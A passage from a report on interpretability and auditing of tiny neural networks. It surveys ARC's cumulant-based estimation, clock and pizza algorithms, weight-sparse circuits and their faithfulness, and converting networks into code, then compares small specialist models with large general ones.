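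The 432-parameter record may reflect limited effort more than a limit on what people can understand. ARC says the field has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding very complex ones, and two volunteers got quite far in their spare time. That is a fair reason to expect the record to rise. But auditors would have to repeat the effort for every leaf, so this helps the case for small leaves less than it seems to.

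### Networks that nobody has trained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had more success with much larger networks whose parameters are random, where it can beat sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, describes the method. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by a table of parameters, and every layer except the last then applies ReLU. The researchers draw every parameter from a bell curve, then estimate the average of each output over inputs that also come from a bell curve.

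The method, cumulant propagation, works upward from the input. In a network with 256 neurons per layer, each neuron in the first layer adds up 256 inputs multiplied by random parameters. A sum of this kind follows a bell curve itself, with an average of zero and, at the scale ARC uses, a variance σ² of about 2. ReLU replaces the negative half with zeros, and the average of the result is

σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.56

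A neuron in the second layer adds up 256 of these cut-off numbers, again with random weights. The cut-off numbers do not follow a bell curve, but a sum of so many of them nearly does. The algorithm treats this sum as a bell curve with small corrections, expressed as cumulants. The first cumulant of a quantity is its average, the second is its variance, and the third measures how lopsided it is. For a bell curve, the third and all later cumulants are zero. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants, including those that link several neurons, from the cumulants of the layer below, up to a chosen order.

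For a network of width n and a small error ε, the number of operations is proportional to n²/ε² for sampling and n/ε² for ARC's best algorithm. At any fixed depth, the algorithm therefore needs fewer operations than sampling once the network is wide enough. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, its advantage held for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. The algorithm often took longer to run, however, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize it for real hardware.

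The advantage was greater for rare events. With the compute needed for N samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, whereas the N samples would usually not include even one such event.

The network in this test has 5 × 256² = 327,680 parameters, about 760 times as many as the bids network that ARC cannot explain. Random networks are easier because the corrections to the bell curve stay small and follow general laws, but training creates exceptions. In the network for ten bids, for example, neuron 4 is positive at the end only if the last bid was the highest, so it is zero about nine times out of ten. A bell curve describes this poorly, and the network's sums have 16 terms, too few for the irregularities to average out.

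For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which of the more complicated statistics matter and updating that advice at each step of training, but it has not yet made this work. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026) describes the research as a bet that good methods for random networks can be adapted as training proceeds, and states that even the random case is unfinished. ARC reasons that a trained network still contains the disorder it started with. Attempts to explain networks often leave something unexplained, and nobody can tell whether it matters without a good theory of disorder.

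Even complete success would not produce an account that people can read, because each estimate relies on thousands of cumulants, and a reader can learn very little from them about what the network does.

### A contest and a counterexample

ARC organized the challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests. Entrants write a program that receives the parameters of a random network and estimates the average of each neuron in its last layer. They may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd ranks the programs by their error and by how much of a fixed computing budget they use.

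The best method depended heavily on the network's depth. In the warm-up round, with eight hidden layers, the best programs appeared to be variants of ARC's method with learned corrections. Phase 1 used 32 layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods there tended to be variations of sampling. A participant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, offers a reason. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated averages, and later layers neither shrink nor enlarge it, so the errors add up across all 32 layers. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at a depth of four to 1.3-fold at 32. The survey leaves out the entrants with the best scores, who published nothing about their methods.

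For Phase 2 the organizers chose networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. In September one team's cumulant method had a squared error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, close to the leading entries' 1.7 to 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and final results had apparently not been made public by early December.

AI systems are now good enough at mathematics to take part in this research, but their main contribution so far has been to disprove a stronger version of ARC's matching sampling principle. That version held that mechanistic estimates can always do slightly better than sampling, not just as well. Sampling's squared error after n samples is proportional to 1/n, so the sum of these errors grows without limit as n increases. Under the stronger conjecture, some mechanistic method would always have squared errors whose sum stays finite. Hilton,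 Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof language Lean.

The original principle remains a conjecture. Losing the stronger conjecture matters mostly for practical reasons. It would have replaced "mechanistic", which has only an informal definition, with a purely formal goal. AI systems are much better at pursuing formal goals, so ARC could have had them search for estimators directly. Hilton and colleagues still sometimes use the stronger property as a hint for AI systems, and several of the methods they have found have it. They call the person-year they spent on the conjecture a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI would probably be able to settle such a question soon.

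### Clocks and pizzas

Long before AlgZoo, researchers had offered detailed explanations of trained networks, such as Nanda and colleagues' analysis of modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that such an explanation may not carry over to other networks with the same task. They trained small networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 positions and found that the networks did not all use the same algorithm.

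In both of the main algorithms, the network places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle α = 2πka/59, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the sequence 0 to 58 winds around the circle, and b gets an angle β in the same way. The clock algorithm adds the angles, using rules such as

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

This requires multiplying one input's numbers by the other's. Transformers can do this with attention, which sets how much weight each part of the input gets. The networks with ordinary, trainable attention used the clock.

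The other networks, whose attention was fixed in advance, learned what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The midpoint's direction depends on (α + β)/2 and so determines the sum, and its distance from the centre is |cos((α − β)/2)|. The network can compute the answer from these with a step that acts like taking absolute values, without multiplying the inputs.

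The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. If two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. For 0 and 30 with k = 1, the midpoint is only about 0.03 from the centre. With k = 2, the same two numbers lie close together and their midpoint is almost 1 from the centre. A network can therefore compensate by using several circles, and some of the networks did this by running several imperfect pizza algorithms in parallel and combining their answers.

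Zhong and colleagues could switch networks between the clock and pizza algorithms by gradually changing the width or the strength of attention. They also found networks with more complicated algorithms, some of which placed the numbers on lines or looping curves. An audit of one network is therefore weak evidence about another trained on the same task and data. If an auditor approved a clock and the builder then retrained the leaf with a slightly different design, the new leaf might be a pizza with different weak spots.

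Networks do not always differ this much. The networks that Gross and colleagues trained all worked in essentially the same way, but many of those that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained did not fit a single explanation. An auditor cannot know in advance which situation applies. The auditor also cannot assume that a network uses the algorithm a person would, as the pizza networks show.

### A network without a short rule

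Modular addition is also a favorable case because researchers chose it partly for its neat solution. In 2023 the AI researcher Stephen Casper set a fairer test by publishing trained networks without revealing the rule that had produced their training labels. The task was to find both the rule and how each network worked.

The second network was a small transformer that takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Plotted for all 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113), the correct outputs form a black-and-white picture with curved shapes and horizontal bars. The network gives the correct output for 98.6% of the pairs. Two researchers worked out most of its mechanism in about 24 working hours, followed by a couple of days of further tests.

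They first fixed the network's attention at its average, which removed most of the complications and still left 92.7% of the labels correct. The simplified network was close to a lookup procedure with two filters. Each filter looks up a score for the first number in one list and a score for the second in another, adds them, and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The network outputs 1 if the pair passes both filters. The four lists, each with one score per possible symbol, and the thresholds reproduced 91.5% of the full network's outputs.

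The researchers could find no formula for the scores. They concluded that the network had mostly memorized the picture in compressed form and filled in the gaps. Nobody could recover Casper's rule from the network's parameters, they said, because the network had never learned it. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He had set the challenge partly because he thought researchers picked problems that suited their methods and so came to believe that networks generally discover programs. He also wanted to know why the network made mistakes only near the curved edges of the picture.

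The solvers did not regard the missing rule as a failure, because they had set out to explain the network and the rule was not in it. This is the right view for an audit, since an account that stated Casper's rule would have been short and readable but would have misdescribed the network. However, the account they did find is a set of score lists that gives the wrong output for 8.5% of the pairs. An auditor would do better to run all 12,769 possible pairs and replace the network with the resulting table. This can't be done for the maintenance leaf, which may receive any sentence a technician can write.

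### Small networks with long explanations

The networks in the table below differ greatly in size, and the larger ones have not been understood to the same standard as the smaller ones. The figure of 260,000 parameters for Casper's network covers only its layer of 1,024 neurons.

| Network | Task | Standard reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters, trained | Position of the second-largest of two numbers | Full understanding; the error rate of 1 in 13,000 follows from the parameters |
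| 32 parameters, trained | The same for three numbers | Probably full understanding; estimates about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 parameters, trained | The same for ten numbers | Rules for five of 16 neurons; no adequate estimate of accuracy |
| Small transformers, trained | Adding on a clock face | Main algorithm known; it varies between networks, and one stage was long unexplained |
| 100 small networks, trained | Combining rearrangements of five objects | Proof of at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, none for about half |
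| Over 260,000 parameters, trained | Casper's picture | Simplified account that matches 91.5% of outputs |
| 327,680 parameters, random | None | Better estimates of the average output than sampling; no readable account |

Premise 3 of the case for small leaves, that people can audit a tiny model completely, therefore currently holds only for networks with a few dozen parameters. Even the smallest classifiers that Texas Instruments lists are much larger, with about 500 parameters.

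Shrinking a network limits how long its explanation needs to be, because a full list of its parameters can serve as a last resort. A much shorter explanation may not exist, however. Training rewards correct answers, and a network can reach them through a neat algorithm, a compressed list of cases or a mixture of approximations that happen to work together.

Making a network smaller may make it harder to read. The tidy hand-built network for ten bids needs 22 neurons, while the trained one has only 16. Its neurons probably share work that the hand-built network keeps separate, which would explain why removing almost any of them does so much damage. If so, a builder who wants readable leaves should sometimes choose a larger network with simpler connections over the smallest one that can do the task.

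## Networks trained to be readable, and networks turned into programs

A builder who wants an auditable component can train a network to favour simple connections as well as right answers, or can convert the finished network into ordinary code. Both approaches have progressed since 2023, but most of the networks researchers have converted successfully do jobs that a programmer could have coded directly.

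### Training with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit. The researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. A zero weight is in effect a missing connection, so each neuron in these weight-sparse models has only a few connections.

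Training begins with an ordinary dense network, in which almost no weights are zero. After each update, the procedure keeps the weights farthest from zero in every table and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually to a chosen target, about one weight in 1,000 for the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return if a later update moves it far enough from zero.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they pruned the model to find the circuit with the fewest nodes (neurons and similar small units) that could still reach a loss of 0.15. Loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and 0.15 corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. Pruning is a kind of training, but it leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts only which nodes stay switched on. It freezes the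 rest at their average values.

The circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict Python code equally well. Models with more neurons but the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to read. This fits the suspicion that the smallest network for a task is not always the easiest to read.

Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits that looked simple. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is one nonzero weight. It works like this:

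1. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
3. A positive value there favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

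Another of the circuits decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It gives every opening bracket a fixed value, averages this value over all the tokens so far (a token is a word, a symbol or a fragment of a word), and predicts two brackets if the average passes a threshold. The researchers realized that this method should fail on long lists. If the fixed value is 1, two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 100 tokens they average only 0.02, which is less than a single bracket among 10. The full model and dense models of similar ability did close long nested lists with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake. This kind of result is useful to an auditor because the explanation exposed a failure that none of the original test cases covered.

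Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists both problems. They matter less for leaves than for large language models. A tiny model needs so little computation that even a 1,000-fold increase may be practical, and tens of millions of weights are far more than people could audit anyway.

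Explaining the circuit for one task falls far short of auditing the whole model. The string circuit's main components, two neurons and two attention channels, have 41 edges, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The other 32 presumably contribute to other behaviour. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

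### Circuits that the full model may not use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple English stories. Weight-sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked readable, but several tests suggested that they did not show how the full models worked.

One test used a nonsense task. Given a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to continue with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, continuing with "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but pruning should not have found one for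 it at all.

In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could either match the first name's gender or choose the opposite of the second's. The full model was still right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the second name and almost always failed when both names had the same gender.

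Individual nodes also changed roles. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. In the circuit for "he" and "she", attention spread evenly over the sentence, whereas in the full model it focused on the name.

A reply to Drori's post suggests an explanation. A large network has many nodes that push its output in different directions. If pruning can switch off any combination of them, it can find one that makes the effects cancel so that the few remaining nodes produce almost any result. The commenter recommends letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch off and which to leave on, so that a circuit passes only if it works under the worst choice.

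Drori replaced discarded nodes with zeros to get smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have made the circuits more faithful but larger, with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The tests therefore don't show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong, only that small size, readability and good performance on a task are not enough to establish that a circuit is faithful.

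Drori blames the pruning rather than weight-sparse training. This matters for leaves because a complete audit has to cover every weight, so it would not use pruning to decide which weights to ignore. A builder who needs only one task could also discard the full model and use the pruned circuit as the leaf. The circuit would then not need to match the original, because the auditor would be reading the network that runs. It might work less well than the original, as the pronoun example shows, but an auditor could see that it looks at the wrong name.

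### One weight at a time

The smallest of Drori's sparse models has about half a million nonzero weights. Explaining them all at nine weights a day, the pace for the string circuit, would take about 55,000 researcher-days. The work would presumably speed up as people learned to recognize common patterns, but a practical audit would still need automation.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated part of the job. They set one weight to zero and measure how the model's predictions change at each token of a large text. They then give a language model the places where the predictions changed most, and it writes up to 100 candidate descriptions of what those places have in common. Each description is a short Python function that returns true or false for any position in a text. For instance, one weight in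 OpenAI's model seems to matter only at the words "import" and "from".

To score a description f, they compare four versions of the model:

- L₀ is the loss of the intact model.
- L₁ is the loss with the weight switched off everywhere.
- L(f) is the loss with the weight switched on only where the description is true.
- L(not f) is the loss with the weight switched on only where the description is false.

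The score combines two quantities:

recovery = 1 − (L(f) − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L(not f) − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose switching a weight off raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If switching it back on only where the description is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If switching it on everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3409, inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. Without this limit, a weight could pass with a description that was true almost everywhere and therefore not useful.

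A description can also fit the text it came from by accident. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each one on ten further pieces of text and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high. They sampled nonzero weights from the models' MLP layers:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Held up on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's weight-sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
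| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is large and widens under the stricter test. Each experiment switches off a single weight and leaves the rest of the model intact, so Drori's objection to pruning does not apply. The exact percentages are less certain, because pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

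Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have explanations, because they also count the zeros. That describes the models fairly, but an auditor already knows that a zero weight does nothing. At least 85% of the weights that do something still lack a reliable description. Some of them may have simple roles that the Python functions could not express, such as tracking whether a string is still open.

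The method also doesn't show what a weight computes, only when it matters. In OpenAI's model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and several of them each matter for numbers of a particular length (one, two or three digits). An auditor would still have to work out how the neuron combines these signals and what later layers do with the result.

### Sparse factors and sparse activity

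Two papers from later in 2026 look for ways to get sparsity with less computation. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a dense model that is already trained. It replaces a table of weights, W, with the product of two tables, A and B, that are mostly zeros. This creates a row of new units between A and B, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The researchers applied this method to every attention and MLP table in the smallest version of GPT-2, and to one table in a 27-billion-parameter model.

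The product AB only approximates W, so an explanation of AB may not be true of the original model. For a leaf, the builder could again avoid this problem by running the approximation instead of the original. Yan and colleagues still judge their results by pruning the model for particular tasks and replacing the discarded units with their averages, so their method does not provide a complete audit either.

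*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Its model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only the eight most active pass on a signal at any token. A language model described each of 100 neurons and then used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicts the stories equally well and 50% for guessing.

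This sparsity seems to require only a moderate increase in the total number of neurons. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight while keeping the loss the same took about 2.3 times as many neurons in total. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense network to imitate the sparse layers, each of its neurons mixed the roles of about 150 neurons in the sparse layers. This result is direct evidence that compressing a network can make it harder to read.

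They also extracted circuits for individual predictions. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat" almost as confidently as the full model. Across 15 other examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons. However, each circuit explains only one prediction in one sentence, which is even narrower than a circuit for a task.

### From a network to Python

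Researchers can also try to recover the algorithm a network has learned and write it as a program. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, an automatic method for doing this with recurrent networks, which keep a memory as ARC's bids leaf does.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task without error, then rewrites its weights in a simpler form without changing any output. Next it examines the memory states that occur while the network runs. On many tasks these states form tight clusters, as if the memory held a few whole numbers or yes-or-no values. MIPS labels each cluster and records in tables which next label and output follow from each label and input. Finally, it searches for short formulas that reproduce these tables.

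For adding two binary numbers, the memory has four clusters, which represent one digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS turned them into two rules, where s and t are the next digits of the two numbers:

output = carry XOR s XOR t

new carry = 1 if carry + s + t is more than 1, and otherwise 0

This is the method children learn for adding on paper, applied to binary digits. The researchers then used a program-checking tool called Dafny to prove that the code is correct for binary numbers of any length, which no amount of testing could have shown.

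MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison dates from January 2024 and is weak evidence about current language models. The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network had already learned perfectly, so MIPS failed to extract a correct program from almost half of the networks that worked. One of the tasks it failed was finding the highest number so far, which a bids leaf needs to do.

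Code is not always easier to understand than a network. For the task of summing the last five numbers, MIPS produced a clear program that stores the numbers and adds them. Without the step that simplifies the weights, it produced an equivalent but longer program full of lines such as "next_a = −b + c + 190". Both are correct Python, but a reader would need patience to work out what the longer one does.

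### Transformers that convert into code

Michaud and colleagues built MIPS for recurrent networks. Friedman, Wettig and Chen had already found a way to train transformers so that each one corresponds exactly to a Python program (*Learning Transformer Programs*, 2023). Each part of the network can read only certain named variables and perform only simple operations, such as finding a matching token, counting matches or looking up a value in a table. Early in training, a part can use a mixture of several variables, but the procedure gradually forces it to use just one, so the finished network translates directly into code. The method struggled with longer inputs, and the programs could still be complicated and hard to follow.

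Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) returned to these models in October, in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*. One of their programs takes a list of up to seven digits and reports how often each digit appears. It was right on every list in a random test sample, but a search for counterexamples found that it failed on seven copies of the digit 4. The code showed that the program correctly counted seven, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example required a seven.

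A similar model gave wrong answers on 42 of the 335,922 possible lists, or about one in 8,000. Readable code helped people find and fix the cause. Lee and colleagues added more examples with high counts to the training data and trained five new models. When tested on every possible list, all five made no errors.

The results were much worse for a program that ranks digits by how often they appear. It has more than 2,000 lines of code and 96 learned components, and even the best version got only 57.6% of test lists completely right. Lee and colleagues could not recover the program's overall method, but they could trace particular mistakes. In one case, the program correctly counted two 3s, but a later step used this count in a way that favoured the wrong answer.

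Converting a network into code can also make it less accurate. One model for adding numbers got 90.5% of the sums right while it could still use mixtures of variables, but the program extracted from it at the same point in training got only 14.2% right.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, showed that small transformers sometimes contain short programs without any special training. They first translated the whole network into a programming language designed to match the operations of a transformer. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a text, the translation had 16,201,616 lines. They then removed every line they could without changing the answers much, which left three lines. The short program calculates each character's share of the text and picks the character with the largest share.

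Whether a network can be turned into a program depends on how well it has learned its task. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They obtained short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network handled the longer inputs, and for none of the three on which no network did. On another set of tasks, recognizing simple artificial languages, they succeeded for nine of the 14 networks that handled the longer inputs and none of the three that did not. A network that has found a general rule, which is what builders want anyway, is therefore much easier to convert than one that relies on shortcuts.

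The standard for success was fairly loose, though, since a program counted if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. The researchers think a whole language model probably can't be expressed as a simple program because its training data is too varied, but it may contain short programs for individual tasks.

Other researchers have extended conversion to tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS could not handle. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, designed a transformer whose attention only copies numbers from one place to another. All the arithmetic takes place in tiny networks that usually have just two inputs, and a program searches for a formula that matches each of them. For the larger of two numbers x and y, the extracted code simplifies to

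larger = y + ReLU(x − y)

If x is larger, the formula adds the difference to y, and otherwise it adds nothing. The method matched MIPS on most of the tasks that both could attempt. On a task about motion in a magnetic field, however, the extracted program was right only 2% of the time.

### Whether an audited leaf should stay a network

Anyone who has completely audited a leaf can write what it does as a program and run that program instead of the network. If so, a fully understood leaf never needs to remain a network, and auditing it is only a step toward replacing it with code.

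The program would often be better than the leaf. It doesn't have to copy the network's mistakes, as ARC's more accurate hand-built networks show, and programmers can use debuggers and proof tools on it. Ought describes a pressure to train all of a system's components together. The program would be less exposed to this pressure, because retraining the networks around it doesn't change ordinary code.

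Every network is already a program, so replacing a leaf with a new program is worthwhile only if the program is easier to understand than the network. ARC's 432-parameter network can be written as a few lines of Python and a table of numbers, but writing it that way explains nothing. Lee and colleagues' 2,000-line program shows that a replacement can fail this test even when every line is readable. This concern applies only to leaves that nobody fully understands yet, because a complete audit already provides a readable account of the leaf.

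Weaker kinds of audit do not produce a replacement for the network, so a builder who has only these must keep it. An estimate of a leaf's accuracy cannot classify a sentence, and neither can a proof that the leaf is right at least 95% of the time. Descriptions of when individual weights matter also do not combine into a program that can.

There may also be practical reasons to keep a leaf that people fully understand. It might run faster on chips designed for neural networks, which is a good reason if the difference matters. The owner might also want to retrain it as the work changes, but that is a weaker reason because each new version needs a new audit, and editing a program may be easier.

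The argument is therefore largely right for complete audits, but it helps most with tasks that need it least, because programmers already know short, exact rules for them. The adder, the character counter and the formula for the larger of two numbers are all such tasks. Training a network and extracting its program makes more sense when nobody knows the rule but there is reason to think a short one exists.

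The maintenance leaf probably has no short rule. An auditor might still extract part of one, such as a list of phrases that almost always report a fault, and the builder could move that part into code. The network would then receive only the sentences that the code could not handle, much as in Gowda's 3D editor. Less work would depend on an opaque model, but the network would be left with sentences like "belt has maybe a month left", for which people are least likely to find a readable rule.

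## What a small model can and cannot do

The case for small leaves assumes that a tiny model can do each task well enough (premise 2). Evidence that small language models can match large ones on narrow tasks has grown quickly since 2025. But even the smallest of these models is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the largest network that anyone has come close to fully auditing.

### Three meanings of "small"

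In research on explaining networks completely, a small network has tens or hundreds of parameters. Engineers who put networks into motors and sensors usually mean one that has thousands to millions of parameters and does a single task. Texas Instruments' classifiers are at the low end, starting at about 500 parameters. A small language model typically has hundreds of millions to a few billion. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) define it as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds fast enough to be practical for one user. They were comfortable counting most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as small.

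Models called "small" vary widely in size, and people sometimes assume the larger ones have the advantages of the smaller ones. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026), which describes a medical system, recommends a model with 7 billion parameters partly because its internals are easier to probe and explain than those of a model with over 100 billion. That may be true, but the recommended model is still about 16 million times the size of ARC's 432-parameter network, which nobody has fully explained.

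### From 432 parameters to 26 million

The gap is easiest to measure for tool calling, because some developers offer language models only for this task. A tool-calling model receives a request and a list of functions that a program can run, and it answers with the name of a function and the values to give it. For "What's the weather in San Francisco?" it should pick the weather function and fill in the city.

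Needle appears to be the smallest language model available for tool calling. The makers of Cactus, software that runs AI models on phones and watches, released it in May 2026. Ndubuaku argues in *Needle* that tool calling needs little reasoning and no stored facts, because it consists of matching a request to a tool, copying out the values and writing them in the right format. The model therefore has no MLP layers. Ndubuaku reports that it beats several models with 270 to 600 million parameters on single calls, but gives no scores. One user's model card, *Needle: KAIYA Tool-Calling Model*, describes a version with 26,315,421 parameters, tuned for 45 tools, and reports that 94% of the calls were exactly right.

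Needle is therefore about 61,000 times as large as ARC's network for ten bids. If that network filled one printed page, Needle would fill about 120 books of 500 pages each. Needle is about 820,000 times as large as the 32-parameter network, the largest that ARC more or less understands.

The leaves below this gap, such as the bids leaf or addition on a clock, take in a few numbers and have an exact answer. Sensor classifiers are either slightly above 432 parameters or well into the gap. Leaves that read free text are mostly above it. A network needs at least one parameter for every word it treats differently, so a vocabulary of 1,000 words needs at least 1,000 parameters, more than twice 432. Language models usually store hundreds of numbers per word.

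A small network may not do its task well enough. If ARC's network for ten bids erred as often on real bids as on test lists, an auction house using it would charge the wrong price in about 47 of every 1,000 auctions. The ten-parameter network almost never errs, but it can handle only two bidders.

### Where small models match large ones

Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia make the best-known case for using small specialists in agents, AI systems that carry out a job by calling models and tools over many steps. Most of the model calls are narrow and repetitive, and the surrounding code requires the answer in one fixed format. They argue that a small model can learn such a task through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. They suggest recording a large model's calls, grouping similar ones, and fine-tuning a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples from each group.

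According to *Exstill* (2026), a report on a new processor, Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the large-model calls in three open-source agents. They did not test this estimate by replacing the calls. Much of their other evidence is published test scores, such as those of an 8-billion-parameter Salesforce model that beat GPT-4o at tool calling.

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, June 2026) compares a small model with large general models on relation extraction, which means finding how two things named in a text are related, such as a person and a birthplace. The small model had about 500 million parameters and was fine-tuned on this task, while the large models received only a brief instruction. The paper reports F1, which combines the share of reported relations that are right with the share of true relations that the model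 finds. A perfect score is 1. On general texts, the small model averaged 0.83, GPT-5.4 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.66.

Christou and Tsoumakas say small models are not inherently stronger. The fine-tuned model had been trained on many labelled examples from the same datasets, and the general models had been given none. RoBERTa, an older type of model that only assigns labels, also beat both large models after training on the task, so training on the right examples mattered more than the kind of small model.

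FunctionGemma, a tool-calling model with 270 million parameters that Google released in December 2025, also depends heavily on such training. VentureBeat gives its accuracy on Google's own test of phone commands as 58% before fine-tuning and 85% after. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, tested it without fine-tuning on 30 other tasks, and it failed every one. They gave each model the same eight tools and arranged the tasks in six levels, with five tasks at each level and several wordings of each task. These are some of the pass rates:

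| Level | FunctionGemma, 0.27 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Qwen3.5, 2 billion | Ministral 3, 3 billion | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions without tools | 0% | 80% | 44% | 72% | 80% |
| Call one tool | 0% | 44% | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Call two tools in a row | 0% | 39% | 80% | 56% | 82% |
| Choose the next step from a result | 0% | 4% | 40% | 16% | 51% |
| Combine sources that may conflict | 0% | 8% | 32% | 20% | 42% |
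| Plan many steps under fixed constraints | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 10% |

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the table doesn't show how small models compare with the best models of late 2026. It does suggest that decomposition suits small models. Readable code can connect the steps and choose between branches, so many leaves need only the abilities in the first two rows. Even for those abilities, the smallest models that reliably passed 80% of the time had 4 billion and 3 billion parameters. An 80% pass rate may be far too low for one leaf, since errors can add up across leaves.

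Quirke and colleagues, who want a router to send each query to the most suitable model, claim that specialists consistently beat generalists in high-stakes and knowledge-intensive fields. But most of the results they cite show that routing among models can beat using any one of them, which would be true even if all the models were large and general.

### Conventions that only the labels contain

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, November 2026) tested a general model on tasks from 24 papers, in most of which researchers had built a model for one task. The general model, Jev, answers multiple-choice, rating and yes-or-no questions with probabilities. It received each paper's definitions but no training on the paper's task. Jev matched or beat the paper's own method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had learned from the paper's labelled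 data.

Jev scored lower on 34 test sets. For 18 of them, Šuppa and Kopčan attributed the lower score to a labeling convention that was not clear from the label's name, which was the most common cause. In one dataset of hateful posts, for example, people had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the superiority of the writer's own group. Jev took the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while people had given it to 150.

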